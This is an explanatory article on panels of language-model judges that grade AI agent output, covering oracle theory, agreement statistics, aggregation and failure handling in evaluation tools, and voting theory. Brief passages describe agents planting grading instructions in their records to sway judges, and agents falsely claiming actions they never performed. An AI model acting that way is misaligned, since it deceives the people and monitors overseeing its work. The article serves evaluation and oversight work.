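# Panels of language-model judges for grading the output of AI agents in production

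## Grading agent output when no right answer is known

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, calling software tools and acting on what they return. Companies use agents to answer customers, process claims and write code, and they need to know which outputs are good. For much of this work, nobody has written down the right answer in advance, and there is too much output for people to read. Developers often use a judge instead, which is a language model prompted to grade another system's output. A panel is two or more judges that grade the same output separately, plus a rule for combining their verdicts. The central question is when a company can rely on a panel's verdict, and in particular how much weight to give the judges' agreement.

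### Exact checks and judgment

Suppose two support agents at a bank handle the same customer's report of an unauthorised payment. They file identical dispute records, but only one tells the customer that the bank also needs the complaint in writing, and where to send it. Under Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, a bank that requires written confirmation must say so when the customer reports the error orally. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a benchmark of 120 simulated customer-service tasks in six regulated fields.

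A program can compare the filed dispute with the expected one, field by field, and get the same result every time. It can also check the order of events, whether the agent had permission to use a tool, and whether the submitted fields match those the customer confirmed. These exact checks can't settle whether a reply explained the written notice adequately or whether a reassuring sentence amounted to a promise of a refund, so a reader has to judge those questions.

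Yu and colleagues ran seven models on all 120 tasks. Of the 840 runs, 582 ended in the correct business state, but only 116 of those also followed the required process. Of the 466 that did not, exact rules alone flagged 38, a language-model judge alone flagged 329, and both flagged 99. The rules missed about seven in ten of these failures, assuming the judge was right about them.

The gap also appears in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), from the business communications company Dialpad. The paper uses 500 support scenarios built from workflows in real call transcripts. A rule-based checker tests whether the agent called every required tool, recovered from any call to a tool it did not have, and ended the conversation. The model Ministral-8B passed these checks in 86.8% of scenarios, but five language-model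 judges applying a broader standard passed it in 10.8% on average.

### The test oracle problem

Software testers faced this problem long before language models existed. A test oracle is a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour, and the test oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. If a formal specification exists, a tool can test outputs against it. Often none exists, and a person has to check the outputs.

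In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker proposed a way to test programs that people write because they do not know the answer. A different team independently writes a second version of the program, called a pseudo-oracle, perhaps in another programming language. The tester runs both versions on the same input. If the results differ, at least one version is wrong. If they match, the tester gains some assurance, though both versions could contain the same mistake.

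A panel of judges resembles N-version programming, a fault-tolerance technique in which several versions of a program run in parallel and a vote chooses among differing results. In the notation of Barr and colleagues, an oracle with *k* versions accepts when the most common output occurs at least *t* times. Setting *t* to *k* requires unanimity; for odd *k*, setting *t* to half of *k*, rounded up, requires a majority. A panel can use the same voting rules, but its errors are different. Two faulty programs often produce different wrong answers, which shows that at least one is faulty. If judges can only accept or reject an output, any two that are wrong about it will agree, so comparing their verdicts won't reveal the error.

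Agents make the oracle problem harder. One query can have many equally acceptable answers, as Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, and what is acceptable can depend on the context and on who is asking. Comparing outputs with a single expected answer would therefore fail good ones. The same agent may also take different steps and reply differently when it runs again. Many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the record of the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. For a long task, that record can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

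*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had this problem with its own research agent. Users complained that the agent missed readily available information. The engineers had to start tracing its runs in production before they could tell whether poor search queries, a bad choice of sources or failing tools were to blame. Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes them harder to evaluate.

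CXBench checks the outcome exactly by comparing the final records with private facts that come with each simulated customer. Live traffic comes with no such facts, so a bank serving real customers must infer what they wanted from the conversation, the database and its own policies.

### Judges as soft oracles

When no exact check exists, a language-model judge serves as a soft oracle, a source of verdicts that is usually right but can be wrong. "Soft oracle" is not an established term. The closest concept in the testing literature is the probabilistic test oracle, which Barr and colleagues define as one that returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They observe that if such an oracle does sufficiently better than a coin flip, a tester can reach any desired confidence by sampling it repeatedly. That reasoning requires errors to be independent across samples, but a judge that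 misreads a refund policy on one run may well misread it again on the next.

The basis for a verdict also matters. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, reviewed 83 studies in which language models write or act as oracles for software, and found that just over half of these oracles reach a verdict without a specification. They argue that the label "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is produced but not why anyone should trust it. They would ask what one could cite to defend the verdict. For a CXBench judge that might be a checklist item tied to a cited regulation, whereas a judge whose prompt asks only whether a reply was good relies on whatever the model learned in training.

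Exact checks can also have large faults that are hard to see. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced one in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark of simulated customer service. To decide whether an agent succeeded, the benchmark's scoring function resets the database, replays the reference solution, and compares the result with the state the agent left. It does not restore the agent's state afterward. The benchmark's own software captures that state before the reset, so its score is unaffected. Chen's software scored each episode separately after the session had ended, so it read the reference solution's state as though the agent had produced it.

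The faulty procedure recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 episodes. Replaying the agents' tool calls on a clean database gave 2,883, and overall success fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, enough to change which one ranked first. Such faults also affect how judges are evaluated, because researchers often use exact checks to produce the reference labels against which they measure a judge's accuracy. A judge that correctly failed the wrongly passed episodes would have looked inaccurate when measured against Chen's uncorrected labels.

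### What a judge receives and returns

In CXBench, a judge's prompt contains a rubric, a checklist for the task, the task's context, and the recorded conversation and tool calls. The judge returns an overall verdict of pass or fail, a rationale, and a list of findings. For each finding, the judge names one requirement, marks it passed or failed, rates its severity, and cites the event in the record that supports the mark. Because the overall verdict can contradict the findings, a short program reconciles them by failing any run with a failed finding. In 840 runs, the program overturned the judge's verdict twice.

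Dialpad's judges return scores instead. They receive the agent's instructions, the customer's goal, the success criteria, the available tools, the whole conversation and the results of the rule-based checker, but never the name of the model under test. They classify the outcome, give five scores from 1 to 5, flag any action the agent claimed but did not perform, and explain their assessment in two to four sentences. A fixed formula, with thresholds chosen by people, turns this assessment into a verdict. A conversation passes only if it reached an acceptable outcome, scored at least 4 on both following the workflow and respecting the policy's limits, contained no falsely claimed action, and failed none of the exact checks.

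### Counting a judge's mistakes

Yu and colleagues tested their judge, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, by having an expert grade 120 of the same runs for compliance with the required process.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: good | 23 | 4 (false rejects) | 27 |
| Expert: bad | 10 (false accepts) | 83 | 93 |
| Total | 33 | 87 | 120 |

A false accept is a bad output that the judge passes, and a false reject is a good output that the judge fails. The true positive rate is the share of good outputs the judge accepts, here 23 of 27, or 85.2%. The true negative rate is the share of bad outputs it rejects, here 83 of 93, or 89.2%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels, is 106 of 120, or 88.3%. Ten of the 33 runs the judge accepted were bad. These figures probably overstate the judge's performance, since the researchers used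 the same runs to refine it, and they are based on one expert's reading of one agent's work.

Accuracy is even less informative when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a judge rejects 10 of the bad ones, misses the other 50, and wrongly rejects 20 good ones. It is right 930 times, so its accuracy is 93%, slightly below the 94% that a judge would score by accepting everything. Its true negative rate, the share of bad outputs it rejects, is 17%.

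A rejection is also more likely to be a mistake when bad outputs are rare. If the CXBench judge caught bad outputs and rejected good ones at the same rates on traffic where 5% of outputs were bad, then out of 1,000 outputs it would correctly reject about 45 and wrongly reject about 141. About three in four rejections would be mistakes, so whoever reviews them would spend most of their time on good work.

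### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. It has the same weakness as accuracy: two graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always, whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement that chance would produce, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the table above, the expert passed 22.5% of runs and the judge passed 27.5%. Two graders passing runs at random at those rates would both pass 6.2% and both fail 56.2%, so they would agree on 62.4%. The expert and the judge agreed on 88.3%, which gives κ = (0.883 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624), or about 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.19 for the invented judge with 93% accuracy.

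The five Dialpad judges agreed on 84.2% of verdicts on average, with a mean kappa of 0.524. The two measures can rank pairs of judges differently. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed more often than Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B did (88.3% against 83.6%) but had a lower kappa (0.563 against 0.598). This is because GPT-5.5 marked so many conversations as failures that chance would have produced much of the agreement.

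Cohen's kappa compares two graders at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of them. Alpha also allows for missing votes and can treat scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Neither statistic measures correctness when it is computed between two judges. Laskar and colleagues had no human labels, so their results cannot show whether the strict or the lenient judges were closer to the truth. The best agent in their test passed 33.8% of scenarios under GPT-5.5 and 58.6% under Gemma-4-31B.

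A company that relies on one judge gets grades shaped by that judge's strictness and blind spots. Researchers proposed panels of language models in 2024, hoping that judges that make different mistakes would correct one another. Suppose one judge overlooks the missing notice in the bank dispute because the record is long. If two others catch it, a majority vote corrects the error without anyone having to work out which judge was wrong. This is also the reason for drawing judges from several families, meaning models from different developers. But a vote corrects errors only to the extent that the judges err independently. If all three judges mistake a vague remark about paperwork for the notice that the regulation requires, the panel unanimously approves a conversation that broke the rule.

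## How panels are built, according to the tools that run them

In Vally, Microsoft's tool for testing agents, a developer can turn a single judge into a panel by listing several model names, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-mini. The other settings have defaults. According to Microsoft's *Grader* documentation, Vally sends the record of the agent's run to all the judges in parallel, converts each judge's score to a number between 0 and 1, combines the numbers, and passes the output if the result reaches a threshold. Phoenix, an evaluation tool from the company Arize, works similarly. Tools like these differ mostly in small settings, such as how they handle a judge that returns no score, but those settings can affect whether an output passes.

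### Giving every judge the same record

Each Vally judge receives the same trajectory, system prompt and rubric. In Arize's *LLM Jury*, a guide with complete sample code, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all receive the same short prompt asking whether an answer correctly and completely addresses a question. The prompt includes only the question and the answer, so a developer who used it on the bank dispute would have to add the tool calls for the judges to tell whether the agent had filed anything.

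Neither tool shows a judge the other judges' verdicts. Arize cites an experiment on simulated jury deliberation in which the main failure was models anchoring on views they had already seen. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) also collect separate verdicts first, but then have one model merge the findings or moderate a debate among the judges. They never show the moderator the work under review, reasoning that a moderator with its own opinion could suppress dissent by never giving the dissenter a turn.

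Some builders give each judge a different question. Quarkus' *Parallel voting and adaptive model selection* demonstrates a voting component in LangChain4j, a Java library for building agents. One judge scores a short story's style, another its originality and a third how engaging it is, and the program averages the three scores. The pass mark is 8.5 out of 10, so a story with scores of 10, 10 and 5.5 would pass. Judges answering different questions can give different scores without any being wrong, so disagreement in this kind of panel is weak evidence of an error.

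The record also contains text that the agent wrote, some of which may look like a grading instruction. All the judges read the same record, so a planted instruction reaches the whole panel. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* guide describes the precautions that its evaluation framework, Inspect, takes. Inspect surrounds each field of the prompt with markers containing a random code, generated after the agent has finished so that the agent cannot forge them. It also reads only the last grade in a judge's reply, in case the judge quotes a grade from the submission before giving its own.

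### Turning replies into scores

A program has to extract a verdict from each reply. In one of OpenAI's graders, the developer lists the allowed labels and marks which ones count as passing. Vally accepts a binary score, a scale of 1 to 5 (the default) or a scale of 1 to 10. Phoenix's sample code turns "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect" into 1, 0.5 and 0.

Vendors disagree about which scale works best. Arize's *Custom LLM Evaluators* page recommends labels for most tasks, because numeric scores from language models match human judgments less well. LatticeFlow's *Model Scorer* page recommends a range of 0 to 100, on the grounds that judges are better calibrated on a wide scale. A builder with some human-graded examples can test both approaches against them.

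The method of converting ratings to a common scale can also change whether an output passes. The scores in Vally's documentation, 0.80 and 0.60, match ratings of 4 and 3 divided by 5. Mapping 1 to 0 and 5 to 1 would instead give 0.75 and 0.50, so a rating of 3 would fail a threshold of 0.6 that it passes under the first method.

### Combining the scores

In Microsoft's example, an agent explains binary search, a way of finding an item in a sorted list, and the judges score its explanation 0.80, 0.60 and 0.80. The table applies Vally's four rules to these scores with a threshold of 0.7.

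| Rule | Definition | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (default) | Sum of the scores divided by the number of judges | 0.73 | Pass |
| Median | Middle score, or the average of the two middle scores | 0.80 | Pass |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 0.60 | Fail |
| Majority | 1 if more than half of the judges reach the threshold, otherwise 0 | 1 | Pass |

At Vally's default threshold of 0.5, the output passes under every rule.

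With an odd number of judges, the median reaches the threshold exactly when more than half of the scores do, so it gives the same verdict as a majority vote. The minimum reaches the threshold only when every score does, which gives each judge a veto. The mean also depends on how high or low each score is, so one high score can outweigh two failing ones. Scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6 average 0.73 and pass at a threshold of 0.7, although two of the three judges would have failed the output.

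This sensitivity becomes a problem when a judge malfunctions, for example by giving everything the same score or refusing to grade. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that a single such judge can bias an average without limit, and proposes replacing the average with a robust estimator, which a few extreme values cannot shift far. On a scale of 0 to 1, however, one judge in three can move the mean by at most a third, which is still enough to reverse many verdicts. The evaluation library TruLens offers a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. Its *LLM Jury* guide suggests the trimmed mean for three or more judges, but with exactly three it is the same as the median.

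A weighted average multiplies each judge's score by a weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights:

S = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

Phoenix's sample code gives the OpenAI and Anthropic models a weight of 1.0 and the Google model 0.8, to reflect how much the developer trusts each one. TruLens recommends deriving weights from benchmark results, and CVS Health's *Generalized Ensemble* can tune them on labelled data. Modest weights often leave the result unchanged. In Vally's example, the judge that gave 0.60 would need more than twice each other judge's weight to pull the average below 0.7.

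Phoenix also offers a weighted majority vote, in which the label with the most total weight wins. If three judges choose between two labels, the weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 cannot affect the outcome, because any two judges outweigh the third. They can matter if one judge is missing and the other two split, or if all three choose different labels.

Arize suggests selecting training data with an agreement filter, which keeps an example only when all judges return the same label. As Arize describes it, three verdicts of "incorrect" count as agreement. A builder who wants unanimous approval needs a different rule, such as `agg_all` in the source code of MLflow, an open-source platform for machine-learning projects. This rule returns true only if every judge answers yes. MLflow also has `agg_any`, which needs only one yes.

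### What the tools store

Vally saves the combined score, the rule, the threshold and the list of judges. For each judge, it also saves the score, a written explanation, the number of tokens used and a mark for each rubric item. A builder therefore has a record of how each judge on a split panel voted and why, without writing extra code. Inspect also keeps the individual votes with the final grade. Phoenix's sample code writes each judge's label, score and weight, and any errors, into one line of text, but leaves out the judges' reasons.

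Vally also records disagreement as a single number. In the binary search example it is 0.2, which equals the range (the highest score minus the lowest), while the standard deviation would be about 0.09. A range is of little use with pass-or-fail scores, because it is 1 for any split, whether one judge in nine dissented or four did.

The written reasons can reveal more. The rubric in Microsoft's example requires the explanation to mention that the input must be sorted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 credits the agent with mentioning it, while GPT-5.5 marks the explanation down for leaving it out. The judges contradict each other about a fact, which the average of 0.73 hides. Anyone could check who is right by reading the agent's three sentences. A program might also be able to check, since Microsoft's *Grader Catalog* lists a low-cost test for whether an output contains a given piece of text.

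### When a vote is missing

A judge can fail to return a usable vote for several reasons. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes between provider failures, replies in the wrong format, and connection errors, so that an unreliable service isn't mistaken for poor reasoning. *JudgeSense* (2026) treats refusals as a separate category. If refusals were counted as just another label, a judge that refused every request would appear perfectly consistent.

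Even if three judges each failed independently on only 2% of calls, about 59 of every 1,000 outputs would lack at least one vote. In practice, failures may cluster. One judge's context window may be too small for long records, and another judge may refuse whenever a customer describes violence, so the same judge's vote would repeatedly be missing on the same kind of case.

Tools handle missing votes very differently. The table shows what happens to a panel of three. The Inspect entry applies when a judge replied but the program could not find a grade in the reply.

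| Tool | One vote missing | Two votes missing | All votes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vally | The other two decide | The remaining judge decides | The output fails with a score of 0 |
| Phoenix sample code, after a call error | The other two decide | The remaining judge decides | The label is "invalid" and the score is 0 |
| TruLens | The other two decide | The remaining judge decides | Error |
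| Inspect, majority rule | Verdict only if the other two agree | No verdict | No verdict |
| MLflow's built-in rules | Error | Error | Error |

Vally lists failed judges in the stored result, but the overall verdict can still be a pass. A builder might choose the minimum rule, Vally's strictest, so that any judge can block an output. But if the judge that gave 0.60 in Microsoft's example times out, the minimum rises to 0.80 and the output passes at a threshold of 0.7. Removing a score can never lower the minimum, so under this rule a failed judge can make the panel more lenient but not stricter.

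Phoenix's sample code treats two kinds of failure differently. If a call to a judge raises an error, the code leaves that judge out of the average. If the call succeeds but returns no score, the code counts the score as 0 and keeps the judge's full weight. Suppose the OpenAI and Anthropic judges both return "correct". The final score is 1.0 if the Google judge's call raises an error, but 2.0 / 2.8, or 0.71, if it returns no score, even though the answer and the other two verdicts are the same in both cases.

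One remedy when judges fail is a quorum, the minimum number of valid votes needed for the panel's verdict to count. Wang and colleagues let the user set this number, and their debate mode calculates the majority from only the judges that succeeded. UK AISI's Inspect requires a majority of the full panel. If three of five judges respond, two matching votes are enough in the debate mode, but Inspect needs all three to match. A builder therefore has to choose both a quorum and whether to calculate the majority from the full panel or only from the judges that succeeded.

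A panel can also retry failed calls. The judges in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) get up to three attempts per call, whether the request failed or the reply was invalid. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) retries only infrastructure failures and records invalid replies as a separate outcome, because discarding them changes what the study measures. If a judge tends to garble its replies on difficult cases, retrying invalid replies will hide that.

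Inspect does not retry an unreadable verdict. It can retry after other errors, but UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* warns that this may rerun the whole test, including the evaluated model's work. The judges would then grade a new output. A company grading a past conversation should repeat only the call to the judge.

A builder could also keep a substitute judge in reserve. This preserves the size of the panel but may change its strictness, since judges can differ as widely as Dialpad's did. The stored result should therefore identify the judges that voted.

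If too few judges return a vote, the panel may end without a verdict. Inspect excludes such cases from its averages. In AISI's example, a run with one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade has an accuracy of 50%, based on two of its four items. If judges fail more often on difficult conversations, the pass rate will look better than it should, so a builder needs to report the number of unscored items with the pass rate.

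The most cautious choice is to count a missing vote as a rejection. This suits a panel that reviews irreversible actions such as large refunds, but if the rule requires unanimity, an outage at one developer could block all refunds. With the 2% failure rate above, such a panel would reject about 59 of 1,000 outputs even if every judge that responded approved them. The voting rule affects how much missing votes matter. In tests by AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* project, a rule that failed an output on four rejections from 14 judges was robust to missing votes, and a majority rule was not.

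### Breaking ties

Panels with an even number of judges can tie, and so can a panel of three if one vote is missing. In a tie, Vally uses the mean score and TruLens uses the median. With two judges the mean and median are the same, but with four they can lead to opposite verdicts. With a pass threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.0 produce a tie. Their mean is 0.45, which fails, and their median is 0.55, which passes.

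When judges tie, MLflow picks the label that comes first alphabetically. "Fail" comes before "pass" and "no" before "yes", so a tie between those labels rejects the output. A tie between "accept" and "reject", or between "correct" and "incorrect", approves it. Phoenix's weighted majority vote picks whichever tied label it recorded first, so the order in which the developer listed the judges can decide the verdict. Inspect's majority rule returns no verdict in a tie.

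Another judge can break the tie instead. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) removed each of its three judges in turn and found that every remaining pair tied on a meaningful share of cases, which was one reason to keep all three. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* starts with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, and sends any case on which they disagree to GPT-6 Astra. One OpenAI model therefore casts one of the first three votes, and another makes the final decision on disputed cases.

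### Choosing the judges

Many builders exclude models from the panel if they belong to the same family as the model that produced the output, because judges may score their own family's work higher. But if the developer names no judge, Inspect by default uses the model under test to grade its own output, though a setting can make it stop with an error instead.

Excluding judges from the same family as the model under test can also shrink the panel. In *HistGramBench* (2026), models redraw historical mathematical diagrams as code, and judges from three families decide whether statements about the drawings are true. If the first two judges agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, the third decides. Three of the models under test share a family with one of the judges. Excluding that judge leaves two, and the first of them decides alone, even though the two disagree on 18% to 27% of the statements.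 The paper recalculates the results with all the disputed statements counted as false, and then as true, to show how much this could matter. A reserve judge from a fourth family would have avoided the problem.

Microsoft suggests pairing one strong judge with one or two cheaper ones. Apollo Research (2026) found that averaging two cheap models often beat a single run of an expensive one. When votes count equally, though, two cheap judges can outvote the strong one. Microsoft's example has two judges from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, so OpenAI's models form a majority.

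A panel can also change without anyone editing it. UK AISI's *Changelog* (September 2026) notes that two retired DeepSeek model names now point to a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A panel configured with an old name would still run, but with a different judge. If the developer offers a fixed version of the model, using that version's name prevents this. Rerunning the panel on a saved set of graded examples can reveal changes even when the model name stays the same. When someone does edit a judge's model or instructions in the MLflow interface, MLflow saves a new version, according to its *Registering and Versioning Scorers* guide.

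A cross-family panel sends customer records to several outside companies. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that European data-protection law requires a company to have a formal agreement with any third party that processes personal data on its behalf. The paper's tool can replace names with numbered placeholders before the text leaves the company. The same person gets the same placeholder throughout, so a judge can still follow the conversation, but it can't check whether the agent spelled the customer's name correctly.

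### Cost, delay and where the panel runs

Microsoft's cost formula is simple:

cost ≈ items × runs × judges × price per call

In testing, "runs" is the number of times the agent attempts each task. A live conversation happens only once, so runs is 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge reads 20,000 tokens at $2 per million and writes 1,000 at $10 per million. Each call costs $0.05, so three judges grading 1,000 conversations cost $150. Replacing two of them with judges that cost $0.01 per call cuts the total to $70. With records of 100,000 tokens, the three original judges would cost $630.

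Reasoning can add much more to the cost, because developers usually charge for the tokens a model produces while thinking. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* allows each judge at least 128,000 output tokens per call. A call that used 128,000 would cost $1.28 for output alone at the assumed price. Retries and tie-breaking calls cost extra.

HistGramBench's rule suggests that a builder can save money by calling the third judge only when the first two disagree, because a third vote cannot change the majority verdict when they agree. If the first two disagree on 20% of items, the panel averages 2.2 calls per item instead of three. However, the builder has no third vote on the other 80%, so cannot tell where the third judge would have disagreed with the first two.

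Exact checks can also reduce the number of calls to judges. UK AISI's *Multiple Scorers* guide describes a cascade that runs cheap checks first and stops as soon as one passes the output. This works if a pass from the cheap check is conclusive. In CXBench, most runs that reached the correct business state had broken the required process, so a pass on the final state was not conclusive. For such work, a builder would want to stop when an exact check fails and send the outputs that pass to the panel.

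If the judges run in parallel, the panel takes about as long as the slowest one. Judges that need 4, 6 and 15 seconds take 15 seconds in parallel and 25 in sequence. Phoenix's TypeScript sample runs them in parallel, while its Python sample calls them in sequence. Adding judges also increases the chance that one is slow. If each judge independently exceeds 20 seconds on 5% of calls, at least one of three judges will do so about 14% of the time.

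This delay matters most when the panel sits in the request path, where the agent's output waits for a verdict before it reaches the user. TruLens suggests majority voting for such panels and gives hate-speech detection as an example. In the Quarkus story editor, the verdict also triggers a rewrite, and the cycle repeats until the story passes or has gone through five rounds. One story can therefore require up to 15 calls to critics, and every round waits for the slowest critic.

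A panel can instead grade outputs after they are sent, so the customer does not wait and the company can grade only a sample. Microsoft documents judges that run either in a test or through a monitoring service that reads records of live traffic. With 50,000 conversations a day, the three judges in the cost example would cost $7,500 a day to grade everything, or $150 to grade 2%. A 2% sample can estimate the overall pass rate, but no judge reads about 98% of the bad outputs that reach customers. The daily sample would contain about one case of a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000.

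## What voting theory predicts

The basic result about majority voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that voters err independently and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. Under those assumptions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger groups do worse.

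The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, meaning that each toss has a more than even chance of being correct. Over many tosses, the share that are correct gets close to that chance, so the majority is almost always correct.

### Three independent judges

If each of n judges accepts an output with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least m of them accept it is

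P(at least m of n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n. Take three judges that each accept 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. A majority rule accepts a good output with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³, or 99.3%, and a bad one with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%. Unanimity accepts 0.95³, or 85.7%, of good outputs and 0.3³, or 2.7%, of bad ones.

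The majority therefore beats a single judge on both kinds of output. Requiring unanimity stops many more bad outputs but rejects one good output in seven, and that share rises as the panel grows. Nine such judges would unanimously accept only 63% of good outputs.

Condorcet's condition has to hold separately for good and bad outputs. The invented judge described earlier was right 93% of the time overall but accepted 50 of 60 bad outputs. A majority of three independent judges like it would accept 93% of bad outputs, compared with 83% for one judge.

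An output is less likely to be bad if several independent judges all accept it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. One judge from the main example accepts 855 good outputs and 30 bad ones, so 3.4% of the outputs it accepts are bad. Three such judges, if independent, would unanimously accept about 772 good outputs and 2.7 bad ones, so 0.35% of those would be bad, about a tenth of the single judge's rate.

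### Why separate judges still share errors

Voters who never influence each other can still err together because they share evidence, concepts or distractions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Keeping a panel's votes secret therefore does not make them independent. The judges read the same record and usually the same rubric, and developers train them on overlapping text. An agent that confidently but falsely states that it sent a written notice could mislead all of them.

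One response is to treat the judges' errors as independent once the shared circumstances are fixed. This might well hold for a particular record with a particular misleading sentence, but each judge may be more likely to be wrong than right on that record, which breaks Condorcet's other assumption. A later theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for such cases. It requires only that circumstances favour the truth by any given margin more often than they mislead by that margin. Larger panels then still do better, but their accuracy levels off at the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half of any in which they favour neither side.

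The beta-binomial model gives a way to calculate the effect. Each output has its own acceptance probability q, which applies to every judge, and the judges then vote independently. A misleading bad output has a high q and an obviously bad one has a low q. Across outputs of the same kind, q follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with

s = 1/ρ − 1, α = ps, β = (1 − p)s

Here p is the average acceptance rate, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' votes on outputs of that kind. The votes are independent when ρ is 0 and always identical when it is 1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors, so 0.4 is a plausible value for ρ.

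With ρ = 0.4, s is 1.5. For bad outputs p is 0.3, so α is 0.45 and β is 1.05. The chance that all three judges accept is the average of q³:

α(α + 1)(α + 2) / [s(s + 1)(s + 2)] = (0.45 × 1.45 × 2.45) / (1.5 × 2.5 × 3.5) = 12.2%

The chance that exactly two judges accept a bad output is 3α(α + 1)β divided by the same denominator, or 15.7%, so a majority accepts 27.8% of bad outputs. The table also shows the results for good outputs. Its last row assumes that 10% of outputs are bad.

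| | One judge | Majority, independent | Majority, ρ = 0.4 | Unanimity, independent | Unanimity, ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 95% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 85.7% | 90.2% |
| Bad outputs accepted | 30% | 21.6% | 27.8% | 2.7% | 12.2% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are bad | 3.4% | 2.4% | 3.1% | 0.35% | 1.5% |

When judges' errors are correlated, a majority vote loses most of its advantage over a single judge. Requiring unanimous approval still helps, but it lets through more than four times as many bad outputs as it would with independent judges. It also rejects fewer good outputs, because the judges' false rejections overlap. Unanimous approval remains evidence that an output is good, but it cuts the risk of accepting a bad one by a little over half instead of nine-tenths.

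Adding more judges would not restore the lost accuracy. In this model, about 25% of bad outputs have a q above one half, so a majority vote would accept about 25% of bad outputs even with an unlimited number of judges. If the judges were independent, that share would approach zero as more were added.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested the beta-binomial model on panels made by sampling one judge several times. Predictions that assumed independence missed the panels' accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 9.3 on another, while the beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.8 and 0.4 points. They estimated ρ from the same votes, so the test shows that the model can describe a panel, but not that it can predict a new one. The assumption of a common q also fits samples from one judge better than it fits judges from different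 families.

### Effective votes

Researchers often summarise correlation as a number of effective votes, which comes from the variance of an average. Let each judge's vote have variance σ², and let every pair of judges have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n votes contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

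The mean of N independent votes has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal and solving for N gives

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

When the correlation r between judges' votes is 0.4, three judges provide 1.67 effective votes and nine provide 2.14. As the panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/r, so a panel with this correlation cannot provide more than 2.5, however large it is. If the correlation differs between pairs of judges, r can be the average, provided the judges' votes have equal variance. Acharya and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to use panels of three.

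The number of effective votes describes how much the panel's average varies, not how accurate it is. A stable average can still be wrong: nine independent judges that each accept 60% of bad outputs have nine effective votes, but a majority vote among them accepts 73%.

Panels with the same average correlation can also differ in how often all their judges err together. In the main example, each judge accepts 30% of bad outputs and each pair has a correlation of 0.4. Any two judges therefore both accept 17.4% of bad outputs, but all three could accept anywhere from 4.8% to 17.4%.

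At the upper limit, the third judge accepts every bad output that the other two accept, and a majority vote passes 17.4% of bad outputs. At the lower limit, most acceptances come in pairs, and the dissenting judge varies. The majority then passes 42.6% of bad outputs, more than a single judge would pass. Both panels have 1.67 effective votes. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Kam, Zhu and Gray, 1992) shows that the best way to combine dependent votes depends on correlations among larger groups of voters as well as between pairs.

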